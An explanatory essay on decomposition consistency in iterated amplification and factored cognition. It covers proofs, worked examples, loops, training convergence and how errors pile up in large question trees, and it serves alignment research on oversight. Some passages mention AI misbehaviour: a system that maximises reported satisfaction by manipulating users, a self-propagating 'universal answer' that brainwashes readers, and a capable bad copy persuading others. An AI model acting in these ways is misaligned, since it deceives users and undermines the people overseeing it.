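# Decomposition consistency as a signal of truth in iterated amplification and factored cognition

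## Answering by decomposition, and what is required to agree

Decomposition consistency is agreement between the answer a model gives to a question in a single step and the answer it reaches through subquestions. *Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) gives the example "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" A user can ask a language model this directly, or can first ask who was president of the United States when the war ended and then ask who was married to the man the model named. A model that answers correctly gives Bess Truman both times. A model that associates the war with the Roosevelts might answer Eleanor Roosevelt in one step, but Harry Truman and then Bess Truman in two. If the final answers differ, at least one of them must be wrong, and the user can tell this without knowing the correct answer.

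The *direct answer* is the reply given in one step, and the *decomposed answer* is the reply reached through the subquestions. The *decomposer* is the person, program or model that splits the question and combines the results using a *composition rule*. Here the rule only inserts the first reply into the second question and returns the second reply as the answer to the original question. Subquestions can have subquestions of their own. Bottman and colleagues split their example further, with a separate question for the date the war ended. With enough splitting, the questions form a tree. The questions at the bottom, which are answered without being split further, are *leaf questions*.

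### Questions too hard to grade

Answering by decomposition is of interest for questions whose answers people cannot grade. Machine learning depends on a training signal, a measure of how well the system is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A short program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car is driving well. For economic policy or the design of a transit system, no program can compute the score and no single person can take in enough of the problem to judge the result.

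Waiting to see how the transit system turns out would take ten years for each new data point, according to Christiano and colleagues. An alternative is to reward something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but an AI system that maximises this may end up manipulating the users.

Decomposition offers a way around this if people can judge the parts of a task better than the whole. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), gives the example of defending a computer network. A person who could not do the whole job might still split it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two could interact. The same person can do very small pieces, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The question about interactions is easy to leave out, and a decomposer that omitted it could get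 good answers to the other two questions and still miss an attack that involves both servers and routers.

Iterated amplification depends on the assumption that interesting tasks can be decomposed this way. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their 2018 experiments could not test this assumption, because the experiments used toy algorithmic problems with hand-written decompositions. They argue that it is plausible because several copies of a model working under a person's direction need only do somewhat better than one copy alone; a ten per cent improvement would be worth learning from. Human organisations outperform individuals by that much in many fields despite office politics, which should not arise among copies of a model trained only to answer the question in front of them. But Christiano and colleagues also concede that cutting an interesting problem into independent pieces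 can be far less efficient than looking at it whole.

### Amplification and distillation

By December 2014, Christiano had sketched the idea of combining a person and a trained assistant to make a better supervisor. The 2018 paper turned this idea into a training procedure, outlined below.

1. A person takes a question and writes a subquestion that would help with it, and the current model answers the subquestion. After several rounds of this the person, with all the subanswers in view, answers the original question. This step is *amplification*, because the person and the model together should do better than the model alone.
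2. Training adjusts the model so that it gives the same answer directly, with no person and no subquestions involved. This step is *distillation*.
3. The improved model takes over the job of answering subquestions, and the cycle starts again.

At first the model's replies are random, so the person ignores them and answers whatever questions they can unaided. The model learns to copy those answers. The person can then rely on them to answer slightly harder questions, the model learns those answers too, and the process repeats with harder questions. In her summary of Christiano's scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra writes the loop as one line of pseudocode, where H is the human and A is the model: A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)).

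Cotra compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its neural network proposes moves, a search procedure calls the network many times to find better ones, and training teaches the network to predict the search's choices. After enough rounds, the network reaches a *fixed point*, where training on the search's choices no longer changes its proposals. The equivalent for a question-answering model is a complete set of answers that stays the same when a decomposer answers each question again by asking the model subquestions.

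In Go, however, the rules settle who won, and the search works towards winning. Amplification has no such outside objective, which Christiano and colleagues single out as the difference between their method and its predecessors. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person combines the subanswers. In their transit example, the person asks which of two designs is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, then decides how much risk or expense a better service is worth. These are partly value judgements, which the model is supposed to learn along with the facts.

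### Factored cognition and HCH

*Factored Cognition*, the project page of the non-profit Ought, offers a thought experiment about how much thinking people can divide up in this way, a question Ought was presenting work on by May 2018. In fifteen minutes with a computer, you could answer many questions, but probably not one about supersymmetry in field theory if you have never studied the physics. Now suppose that during those fifteen minutes you can delegate up to a hundred tasks to copies of yourself, who also get fifteen minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back at once. Then suppose that every copy has a hundred assistants of its own. Ought calls mechanisms of this kind *factored cognition*. They solve a hard problem through many small and mostly independent pieces of thinking, by contributors who do not know the overall problem.

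Factored cognition is thus a claim, or a hope, about problems, and whether it holds does not depend on anyone training a model. It matters for training because people can inspect small pieces. Ought's 2022 primer *Factored Cognition* contrasts systems whose individual reasoning steps people supervise with systems supervised only by their final results, and it treats factoring as the prerequisite for the first kind.

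HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the limit of this recursion. Christiano, who credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the recursive acronym, defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016. In the definition, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Christiano thought this was the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

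Readers raised some of them in comments under the post. Richard Kennaway asked where the recursion stops. If each Hugh passes on his question unchanged, nobody ever answers it. The recursion stops if each Hugh answers what he can and passes down only smaller questions, so that every chain of subquestions ends at a leaf. Decompositions with this property are called *well-founded*. Christiano conceded that when chains loop, the definition no longer determines a single set of answers.

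Another reader asked what a finite version could do with ten levels, ten queries per person and one day per person, or about 1.1 billion days of work in total. Christiano guessed that the tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day is not even enough to become fluent in calculus. The wider dispute over factored cognition is likewise about whether an enormous number of short efforts can replace one long one.

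### The condition as a formula

Write M for the model and q for a question. Decomposition consistency is the condition

M(q) = A(q, M(s₁), …, M(sₖ))

On the left, M(q) is the direct answer. On the right, s₁ to sₖ are the subquestions into which the decomposer splits q, and k is how many there are. M(s₁) is the model's answer to the first subquestion, M(sₖ) its answer to the last. A is the composition rule, which takes the original question together with the subanswers and returns an answer to q. The whole right-hand side is therefore the decomposed answer. (A no longer stands for the model, as it did in Cotra's pseudocode.)

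The decomposer need not write all the subquestions at the start. In the First Lady example, s₂ is "Who was Harry Truman's wife?", which the decomposer can write only once it has the answer M(s₁) = "Harry Truman", so a wrong answer to s₁ changes which question comes next.

The formula covers one level of splitting, but it can be applied repeatedly. Suppose it holds for q, for each subquestion of q, and so on down to the leaves. Then one can replace every M(sᵢ) on the right with that subquestion's own decomposed answer, and repeat this down the tree, without changing the result. The direct answer to q therefore equals the answer the complete tree would give with the model answering only the leaf questions. This is how a model trained on one level of decomposition at a time could come to approximate what Christiano and colleagues describe as an exponentially large team of copies of the human.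 If the equation holds for q but fails lower down, the direct answer may differ from the complete tree's answer.

Other authors write the same condition differently. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). If that training reached a perfect and stable result, then M = Amp(M), which is the formula above for all questions at once. Christiano's HCH post also describes a version that could use a real prediction algorithm P, in which the system's answer is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting that same system. HCH itself has the same form, with a perfect imitation of Hugh in place of M.

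Strict equality doesn't suit real text, where "Bess Truman" and "Elizabeth Truman" should count as equal. Bottman and colleagues therefore replace it with a score between 0 and 1 that depends on the type of answer. Yes-or-no questions have a different weakness, because each has only one wrong answer, so two routes that both go wrong must agree.

No symbol in the formula stands for the correct answer. Everything on both sides comes from the model or from the decomposer.

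### A check, a target or a definition

The equation can also be used to check a trained model's answers. Someone computes both sides for a question and doubts the direct answer if they differ. Bottman and colleagues do this, using three calls to the model for a two-step question. A mismatch alone does not show where the mistake is, since it may be in the direct answer, a subanswer or the composition rule.

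Distillation makes the equation a training target. It trains the direct answer to match the decomposed one, so any mismatch counts as an error in the direct answer, even when the decomposed answer was wrong. Once this training has worked, agreement is much weaker evidence of truth, because training would have produced it whether the decomposed answers were good or bad. Bottman and colleagues recommend their score as one signal among several, "rather than a standalone training target".

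The equation can also help to define the ideal answer. Christiano's essay *capability amplification* takes this approach. It proposes defining a transformation that improves any policy (whatever determines how a system acts), instead of looking for a definition of a good policy. The ideal is then the result of repeated improvement, and HCH is one attempt to describe that result. This has some appeal for the value judgements in the transit example, since it is hard to say what other standard a person's considered view should meet. It has much less appeal for the question of whether a bridge will bear a given load, because the answer does not depend on what a tree of Hughs concludes.

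### Agreement among samples is something else

Researchers also test language models by asking the same question several times. The answers vary because a model's output usually involves some randomness. *Self-consistency* takes the most common answer, and the level of agreement can serve as a measure of confidence. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

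Neither method needs a decomposer. Both measure how stable a model's answer to one question is, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. If it answers Eleanor Roosevelt ten times out of ten, its samples agree perfectly, but it fails decomposition consistency if its own answers about the president and his wife lead to Bess Truman. A single direct answer may also match a single decomposed answer even when ten more direct answers would have varied. In tests on five models that write out their reasoning before they answer, Bottman and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.39 between their decomposition score and agreement among samples, while self-consistency and semantic entropy correlated with each other at 0.97.

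### What the decomposer would endorse

Suppose somebody asks who was First Lady when Kansas became a state, in January 1861. The president was James Buchanan, who never married, and his niece Harriet Lane filled the role. The two-step decomposer asks who was president and gets Buchanan, then asks who Buchanan's wife was and learns that he had none. Both subanswers are correct, but the decomposed answer, that there was no First Lady, is wrong because the composition rule equates the First Lady with the president's wife. A decomposition and a composition rule form a *valid composition* if they yield the correct parent answer whenever every subanswer is correct, so the two used here do not form one.

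A model that answers "Harriet Lane" directly fails the consistency check here, although it is right. Distillation on the decomposed answer would teach it to reply that there was no First Lady, and it would then pass. Anyone can catch this mistake with a history book, but there is no such reference for the design of a transit system, where the decomposer's answer may be the only standard available. Agreement between the direct and decomposed answers may therefore show only what the decomposer would endorse, rather than what is true.

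## When agreement guarantees a correct answer

Under certain conditions, a model that agrees with its decomposer must be right. Write T(q) for the correct answer to a question q, whatever the model or the decomposer makes of it. Suppose that:

1. The model answers every leaf question correctly, so M(q) = T(q) when q is a leaf.
2. Every composition is valid, so T(q) = A(q, T(s₁), …, T(sₖ)) when q has subquestions.
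3. The decompositions are well-founded, so every chain of subquestions ends at a leaf.

If the model also passes the consistency check on every question that has subquestions, all its answers are correct. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation for validity in its work on training models with composed answers. The equation does not restrict what the composition rule returns when a subanswer is wrong.

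### The proof from the leaves upwards

Give every question a height. Leaves have height 0, and any other question stands one higher than its highest possible subquestion. (Heights are finite if questions and answers have a maximum length, because a decomposer then has only finitely many subquestions to choose from.)

At height 0 the model is right by assumption. Now suppose it is right about everything below some height, and take a question q at that height. All of q's subquestions lie lower down, so the model answers them correctly, and

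M(q) = A(q, M(s₁), …, M(sₖ)) = A(q, T(s₁), …, T(sₖ)) = T(q)

The first equality holds by decomposition consistency, the second because the model's subanswers are correct, and the third by validity. The model's answer to q is therefore also correct. The same argument applies at each successive height up to the top of the tree, which completes the proof by induction.

When a decomposer writes its subquestions one at a time, the first does not depend on any of the model's answers. The model answers it correctly, so the decomposer writes the same second subquestion it would have written if given the true answer. The same holds for each later subquestion.

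If a model passes every check and every composition is valid, a path of wrong subanswers leads from any wrong answer down to a wrong leaf. If all the subanswers had been correct, the rule would have returned the correct answer, so at least one of them is wrong. The same reasoning applies to that subanswer, and to each wrong one below it, until the path reaches a leaf. Someone who finds a wrong answer can follow this path to the leaf if they can recognise the errors along the way.

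A model can pass the check at the top of the tree and still be wrong. Suppose it answers "Eleanor Roosevelt" when asked who was First Lady at the end of the Second World War, and "Franklin Roosevelt" when asked who was president then. If it also correctly answers whom Franklin Roosevelt married, its direct and decomposed answers to the top question agree, but both are wrong. The mismatch appears one level down. If the model correctly answers that the war ended in September 1945 and that Truman was president that month, its decomposed answer about the president is "Harry Truman", which contradicts its direct answer. A user who ran only the top check would miss this error, even though every leaf answer is correct.

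### Leaves that nobody has checked

If we keep the other two assumptions but no longer assume that the leaf answers are correct, each possible set of leaf answers leads to exactly one complete set of answers that passes every consistency check. The check can't test the leaves, because a leaf has no decomposed answer to compare with its direct answer. The composition rules determine the answers one level up from the leaves, then the answers above those, and so on to the top.

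If ten yes-or-no leaves are independent, meaning that the answer to one doesn't restrict the answer to another, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer them. Each way gives a consistent set of answers, but only one set is true.

Suppose the ten leaves ask whether each of ten lines in a server's log looks suspicious. A decomposer combines them in pairs with questions such as "Is there anything suspicious in lines 1 and 2?", whose answer is yes if either line's answer is yes. Combining the results in the same way until one question covers all ten lines brings the number of added questions to nine. The nineteen questions together have 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible sets of answers, and consistency cuts these to 1,024 because the leaf answers determine the other nine. The checks don't constrain the leaf answers themselves, so a model that answers no to all nineteen questions passes every check whatever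 the log contains.

The top-level answer can be correct even when some of the answers below it are false. If only line 7 of a log is suspicious, a model that flags only line 2 is correct that the log contains something suspicious, but an engineer who relied on the flag would check the wrong line.

Each leaf a person checks by hand halves the number of consistent sets of answers. Once they have verified seven of the ten leaves, 2³ = 8 sets remain, and verifying the other three reduces these to one. This saves few checks, since the person still checks ten of the nineteen answers, but those ten are the easy ones. A person can judge whether one line looks suspicious, and if the rules are valid, consistency with those judgements determines the correct answers to questions about the whole log, which would take much longer to judge directly.

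A lot therefore depends on where the splitting stops. In ideal amplification, the person answers the leaves and the model copies those answers, so the leaf answers are as reliable as the person is on small questions. But some questions only look small. A decomposer might well treat "Which of these two transit designs carries more risk?" as a leaf because it is short, but the answer could be wrong in ways that no amount of agreement higher up would reveal.

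### A rule that drops the carry

Shin and colleagues give a small arithmetic example in which the leaves are right but the rule for combining them is wrong. To add two long numbers, a decomposer cuts both into blocks of digits, asks for the sum of each pair of blocks, and writes the block sums side by side. For 1133 + 2244, the block sums are 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, and joining them gives 3377, which is correct.

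For 1160 + 2245, the blocks give 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, so the rule returns 33105 instead of the correct sum, 3405. The 1 in 105 stands for one hundred and should have been carried into the left block, but the rule keeps it as an extra digit.

Both subanswers are correct here. A model that answers 33105 directly passes the check because it agrees with the decomposer, while a model that answers 3405 gets flagged. Distillation would then train the correct answer, 3405, out of the second model, as with "Harriet Lane" in the Kansas example.

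The joining rule works exactly when no carry crosses a boundary between blocks, which means every block sum except the leftmost must fit within the width of its block. The leftmost sum can overflow because there is no block to its left. If each number's right-hand block is two random digits, from 00 to 99, then 4,950 of the 10,000 possible pairs add up to 100 or more. The rule is wrong on nearly half of such problems, and always in the same way, unlike occasional slips in a large tree.

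Better subanswers do not help. Shin and colleagues prove that when every component answer is correct, the error rate of the composed answers equals the error rate of the rule itself. In this case the decomposer can fix the rule by multiplying the left-hand sum by 100 and adding the other, instead of writing 33 and 105 side by side. This gives 3300 + 105 = 3405. The subquestions and their answers stay the same, and the truthful model now passes.

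The truthful model's result follows from the consistency equation. Substituting T for M gives T(q) = A(q, T(s₁), …, T(sₖ)), which is the definition of validity. So the truth is a fixed point of amplification only if the compositions are valid. The converse also holds if the decomposer answers the leaves correctly. With an invalid rule, each way of answering the leaves still leads to a consistent set of answers, but even the set that starts from correct leaves contains a false answer.

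The induction uses a rule's validity only at the question itself and at the questions beneath it, so the joining rule keeps its guarantee for 1133 + 2244 even though it fails for other sums. Shin and colleagues know exactly where their rule fails, which lets them discard problems in which a carry crosses a boundary, but nobody has a comparable list of failures for decompositions of economic policy.

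How one could know that a rule is valid varies a good deal between the tasks in their paper:

- In a maze task, corridors connect a row of rooms, and each corridor opens only at one room's exit and the next room's entry. Every route must pass through those openings, so the shortest route through the whole maze consists of the shortest routes through the rooms with the corridor moves in between. This is a proof, and it covers every maze of this form.
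- In a programming task, the rule joins short text-processing commands with a pipe, which feeds the output of one command into the next. Validity follows from what a pipe does.
- In a question-answering task, the questions come from a dataset, MuSiQue, that supplies a decomposition with each one. The rule is valid if following the supplied decomposition leads to the supplied answer.

The question-answering task is the closest to the tasks amplification would be used for. In that task, whether the decompositions are valid depends on whoever wrote them, and the writer may have missed exceptions such as unmarried presidents.

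### Questions that lead back to themselves

Loops break the guarantee even when every rule is valid. Suppose a decomposer answers "Is this restaurant good?" by asking "Is this restaurant popular?" and copying the reply. It answers the second question by asking the first and copying that reply. Answering yes to both questions is consistent, and so is answering no to both.

In a town where good restaurants are always popular and bad ones never are, both compositions are valid. One of the two solutions is then true, and the other passes the same checks despite being wrong about both questions. There are no leaves to verify, so the induction has no base case. Someone tracing a wrong answer downwards would go back and forth between quality and popularity without reaching the source of the error.

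Other loops have no solution at all. Suppose everyone in a seaside town reads the model's forecast of whether the beach will be crowded on Saturday, and stays at home if the forecast is yes. To answer the question, a decomposer asks what the forecast will be, which is the same question again, and returns the opposite. If the answer is yes it should be no, and if it is no it should be yes. No truth could satisfy this rule either, so requiring valid compositions would exclude it, whereas the pair of restaurant questions slips through. (Allowing probabilities as answers can rescue the forecast. If the rule turns a probability p into 1 − p, then p = 0.5 is consistent.)

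HCH, the tree of humans consulting copies of themselves, has this problem if its humans can ask each other anything. In a comment on Christiano's HCH post, cousin_it pointed out that HCH is a fixed point of a process that probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. One might consist of a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same text as their own answer. Another might be a system irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Since any real system would only approximate HCH, he asked whether the approximation would end up at the right fixed point.

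Christiano made his concession about loops in his reply to this comment. He wrote that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and that he would not count on a method to find the right one automatically.

The universal answer is an extreme case of the restaurant loop. Each person returns the text because the copy they consulted returned it, and nobody needs to have written it. In a well-founded tree, the people at the leaves consult no one, so the text can enter only if one of them produces it unprompted, though it could still spread from there. Well-foundedness rules out answers that have no source, but the composition rule is still poor if a paragraph of text can persuade a person of anything.

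Another commenter, Vaniver, suggested ways for the people in the tree to avoid getting stuck in loops. Hugh, the human in Christiano's definition, could send each question with the chain of questions that led to it, or with a count of how many times someone has already split the problem. A copy of Hugh who is stuck could also report that he made no progress.

A copy who received the whole chain could notice that his question had already appeared in it. But he would also learn what the overall problem is, and factored cognition was meant to work with contributors who don't know that.

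Limiting the number of levels is a less demanding way to end the chains. Rafael Harth, commenting on the same post about two years later, built up one version of HCH level by level. Level 0 is an algorithm's prediction of what the human would say, and each later level is a prediction based on the level before it, so every chain stops at level 0. But if the levels only cut off a loop, the answer at the top depends on where they cut it. In the restaurant example, each level repeats whatever the unaided human said at level 0, so a hundred levels are no better informed than one. The beach forecast flips at each level, so its final answer depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even.

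### How many rounds amplification needs

Training by repeated amplification also proceeds level by level, and when there are no loops one can work out how long it takes. Write M₀ for the untrained model and Mₜ for the model after t rounds. Assume that distillation is perfect, so that each new model gives exactly the answers the decomposer reached with the help of the old one:

Mₜ₊₁(q) = A(q, Mₜ(s₁), …, Mₜ(sₖ))

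We also assume that a person answers the leaves unaided and answers them the same way every time. For example, a decomposer could split the sum 3 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 5 + 9 + 2 + 6 into two sums of four numbers, then split each of those into two sums of two numbers, which the person can add. In this example, the untrained model answers "7" to every question.

| | Sums of two | Sums of four | Whole sum |
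|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 7 |
| After round 1 | 4, 5, 14, 8 | 14, 14 | 14 |
| After round 2 | 4, 5, 14, 8 | 9, 22 | 28 |
| After round 3 | 4, 5, 14, 8 | 9, 22 | 31 |

In the first round, the person supplies the sums of two, and every larger sum is answered as 7 + 7. In the second round, the sums of four are correct because the decomposer can now use correct sums of two. The whole sum is correct after the third round, one round for each level of question, and further rounds change nothing.

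In the general case, too, the leaf answers stop changing after one round. The answers directly above the leaves settle after two rounds, because their inputs no longer change, and each further round settles one more level. A tree with d levels of questions therefore settles after at most d rounds, whatever answers the untrained model gave. The final answers are the only consistent set that includes the person's leaf answers.

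The number of rounds grows with the depth of the tree, while the number of questions can grow exponentially. Completing the ten-level tree of people from the previous section would take over a billion days of work, but ten perfect rounds would be enough to reach its answers. A round is perfect only if the model learns the right answer to every question that might come up at that level, having seen a person answer only some of them.

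Convergence is not evidence of truth. With the rule that joins block sums, training converges just as fast, but to the wrong answer of 33105 for 1160 + 2245. Training also converges if the model answers the leaves itself and nobody corrects it. The leaf answers then stay as they were in the untrained model, and in the server log example, training ends at whichever of the 1,024 consistent sets those answers generate.

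Loops can stop the process from settling. The beach forecast alternates between yes and no forever. The answers to the restaurant questions don't change if they start out the same. But if the model starts by outputting that a restaurant is good and unpopular, each question takes the other's previous answer, so the next model outputs bad and popular, and the one after that outputs good and unpopular again. This cycle repeats even though two consistent solutions exist.

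More generally, if there are finitely many questions and possible answers, there are finitely many complete sets of answers. A deterministic process that moves from set to set must eventually return to one it has already visited, and from then on it repeats. If it repeats a single set, that set is a fixed point. Otherwise, the model cycles through different sets of answers indefinitely.

The order of training also matters. If the model learns its new answer about quality first, it copies that answer when asked about popularity, and the cycle disappears. The untrained model's answer about popularity still determines which of the two solutions it reaches, whatever the restaurant is like.

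### The argument from correct subanswers

*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (Christiano, 2021) makes an argument that amounts to one step of the induction. It proposes experiments on a language model that reads both English and French. Trainers who don't know French would ask the model questions in English about French sentences. They could look up grammar and word meanings and train the model to answer questions about those correctly, but they could not judge a writer's tone.

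Christiano suggested that consistency checks could still apply to the model's claims about tone. For example, a check might penalise a claimed tone that was implausible given the sentence's literal meaning.

In *All of Jonathan Uesato's Comments + Replies*, on the forum LessWrong, Uesato doubted that these checks could substitute for amplification. In amplification, he argued, people check that the subanswers and the reasoning support the conclusion. Failing a consistency check shows that the claim about tone is bad, but passing it need not show that the claim is good.

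Christiano replied that the two are nearly equivalent if the answer is a deterministic function of the subanswers, meaning that the subanswers allow only one answer. The check then rules out every other answer, so if the subanswers are correct and the check passes, the answer is correct.

Uesato accepted the logic but thought the condition was very strong, because it requires the answer to be a function of subanswers that humans know. He thought this would rarely hold in practice. More commonly, people would have some subanswers that did not determine the answer, and there would be any number of other subquestions that nobody had asked. He was not sure how much the point mattered.

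Christiano's condition guarantees a correct answer only if the composition is valid, meaning that the function combining the subanswers gives the true answer. The number 33105 is a deterministic function of 33 and 105, which are both correct, and it passes the check, but it is the wrong answer. The subanswers must also be correct, and if this is established by applying the same argument to their own subquestions, it ultimately depends on the leaves being correct.

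Uesato's worry seems right for tone. Suppose the French text is the single word "Bravo!" and the model correctly reports that it expresses congratulation. The writer could be delighted, or furious and sarcastic. A check against the literal meaning might exclude a few answers, such as that the writer is asking for directions, but it excludes neither of these. The claim about tone may therefore be false even though the subanswer is correct and the check passes.

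One of Shin and colleagues' tasks, finding the longest run of a repeated digit in a string, has the same gap in a form that is easier to examine. A decomposer cuts the string in half, asks for the longest run in each half, and returns the longer of the two. It splits 0111111200 into 01111 and 11200. The correct subanswers are four 1s and two 1s, so it returns four, but the two runs are adjacent in the whole string and form a run of six.

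Unlike in the addition example, a better way of combining the same two subanswers would not help here, because a longest run of four 1s in one half and two in the other is compatible with a correct answer of four, five or six. The halves 11110 and 11200 have the same longest runs as before, but the longest run in 1111011200 really is four, because the 0 separates the 1s. The halves 01111 and 12113 also give the same subanswers, but the correct answer is five.

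Two more subquestions would settle it: how many identical digits end the left half, and how many begin the right half. For 01111 and 11200, the answers are four 1s and two 1s, which join into a run of six. With these subquestions added, the answer to the original question is a known function of the subanswers, so Christiano's argument applies. Somebody has to think of the subquestions first, but that is easy for strings of digits because anyone can look at the join.

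The difficulty remains even though amplification always gives the model a single decomposed answer to match. The person has to write something down, even when the subanswers leave several possibilities open. A person who saw only "four 1s" and "two 1s" would probably write "four", and couldn't tell from those two replies that they needed to ask anything else.

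## How errors accumulate and hide in large trees

The proof by induction requires correct leaf answers and a passed check at every higher question. A real model is only mostly right, and nobody can run every check on a tree with a million questions. So suppose the compositions are still valid and well-founded, but the model sometimes gets a leaf wrong or fails a check.

### Adding up the error rates

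Write εᵥ for the probability that the model answers leaf v wrongly. Write δᵤ for the probability that its direct answer to a higher question u differs from its decomposed answer. If the top answer is wrong, the tree must contain a wrong leaf or a failed check, because otherwise the induction would go through. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

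P(top answer wrong) ≤ Σ εᵥ + Σ δᵤ

The sums run over all the leaves and higher questions. If the decomposer's later subquestions depend on earlier answers, the relevant tree is the one it would build from correct answers.

The bound holds even if the errors are correlated. It is exact when no two errors occur together and each one makes the top answer wrong. If all the errors always occur together, the top answer is wrong no more often than a single leaf. The bound also requires error rates for the questions in this tree, because a model that errs on 1% of its training questions may do much worse on the ones a particular decomposer asks.

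If the server log in the earlier example had 1,024 lines, all harmless, combining them in pairs would take ten levels. A model that passes every consistency check might judge each line correctly with probability 99%, independently of the others. Its top answer would then be right only if all 1,024 leaf answers were right, which has probability 0.99¹⁰²⁴, or about 0.003%. On average, the model would wrongly flag about ten lines. The bound would be 1,024%, which is useless as a limit on a probability. For the top answer to be right 99% of the time, the model can make only about one error per 100,000 lines, and at that rate the bound is nearly exact.

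The same model does far better on a log that contains an attack, because flagging any line, even the wrong one, gives the correct top answer. The number of errors a tree can contain and still give the correct top answer therefore depends on both the correct answers and the composition rule.

### Rules that tolerate errors

A majority vote can be right even when many of the individual judgments are wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking whether most studies of a drug find it effective. Suppose there are 99 studies, and 66 find the drug effective. To get the wrong majority, a model must misjudge at least 17 of those 66. If it misjudges each with probability 1%, it misjudges 0.66 of them on average. The chance that it misjudges 17 or more is then at most 0.66/17, or about 4%, because a higher chance would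 push the average above 0.66. This limit holds however the errors are correlated, and if they are independent the chance is negligible. If the top claim had needed all 99 subclaims to be true, the corresponding limit on the chance of a wrong answer would be 99%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition *ρ-stable* if the composed answer is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε. The two-thirds majority has ρ ≈ 4, and a claim that is true only if all q of its subclaims are true has ρ = q. The error rate grows by a factor of at most ρ at each level, so it grows by a factor of at most ρᵈ over d levels. Three levels of 99-way votes have 970,299 leaves, but if every vote has a two-thirds majority, the leaf error rate grows by a factor of at most about 4³ = 64.

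A very close vote, though, is almost as fragile as a claim that needs everything to be true. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider a vote in which 50 of 99 papers support a claim. One mistaken paper among the 50 would reverse the result.

### Reliability amplification

Voting can also protect individual answers. If a decomposer puts each yes-or-no leaf question to the model three times and takes the majority answer, the leaf goes wrong only if at least two of the three attempts do. With independent errors this has probability 3ε² − 2ε³. For the harmless log, a few votes per line make an enormous difference:

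| Votes per leaf | Error rate per leaf | Chance that all 1,024 leaves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% |

Real errors are rarely independent, since a model that misreads a line once may misread it every time. Voting even raises the error rate on questions the model usually gets wrong, for example from 60% to 65% with three votes.

In October 2016, Christiano proposed *reliability amplification*, a version of this for decisions that have no single correct answer. He thought it was necessary because amplification by itself makes a system less reliable. If an answer depends on ten calls to an agent and each call goes badly wrong 1% of the time, the answer is bad almost 10% of the time, and the next round of amplification builds on that higher error rate.

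In his procedure, three copies of the agent discuss the decision and each propose an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes. Two copies are bad with probability about 3ε², so the case that matters is a single bad copy, with probability about 3ε. Picking one of the three proposals at random would then choose the bad one a third of the time, making the overall error rate ε again. The procedure therefore helps only if good copies can recognise good proposals better than chance.

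Suppose they always can, and that each round of capability amplification multiplies the error rate by ten. An agent's error rate that starts at 0.1% rises to 1%, and the vote reduces it to 0.03%, so the next round starts with a lower error rate. A rate that starts at 1% rises to 10%, and the vote reduces it only to 2.8%. With these numbers, the loop improves reliability only if the agent starts with fewer than about one error in 300. In general, squaring an error rate outweighs multiplying it by a constant if the rate starts small enough.

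Christiano thought it plausible, but not certain, that the balance would be favorable. Copies that hold different good answers may be unable to agree. If an agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good answers don't support each other, a vote cannot get the error rate below 1%. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others might also persuade them. Arguing also leaves the copies less time for the decision itself.

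### Looking for one false leaf

Suppose voting has removed every error except one false leaf in a tree with 1,024 leaves. Every answer above the leaves follows from the answers below it, so all the consistency checks pass, but the false leaf makes the top answer wrong. An inspector who starts at the top and picks one of the two subquestions at random at each of the ten levels reaches the false leaf with probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. The inspector would need 710 random paths to have an even chance of finding it, while reading all the leaves in order would take at most 1,024 checks.

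Checking a random sample of leaves can show that few are false, but it can't reliably show that none are. If the inspector reads 300 of 1,024 leaves and ten of the 1,024 are false, the chance of missing all ten is about 3%. If only one is false, the chance of missing it is 71%. A sample with no false leaves is therefore good support for a claim that needs only most of its leaves to be true, but not for one that needs them all.

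In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) build a proof system on this difference. Their computations query an *oracle*, such as a human judge, that returns answers without revealing how it reached them. If changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers never changes the output, the number of answers someone has to check is roughly proportional to one divided by that fraction, whatever the size of the computation. They cite an earlier result that no such shortcut works for every computation, because some outputs depend on every answer being correct.

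Chen and colleagues think it natural to require this robustness when people are the judges, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few changed judgements would overturn is not very meaningful. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or asking several people. That would help with occasional slips, but not with a log entry that everyone misreads.

### The sum-check protocol

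For some mathematical problems, checking a single random path is enough, even when every leaf matters. The *sum-check protocol* lets a verifier with little time check a long sum that a powerful but untrusted prover has computed. Katz gives its general form in *ZK Proofs*, and a four-line log can illustrate it.

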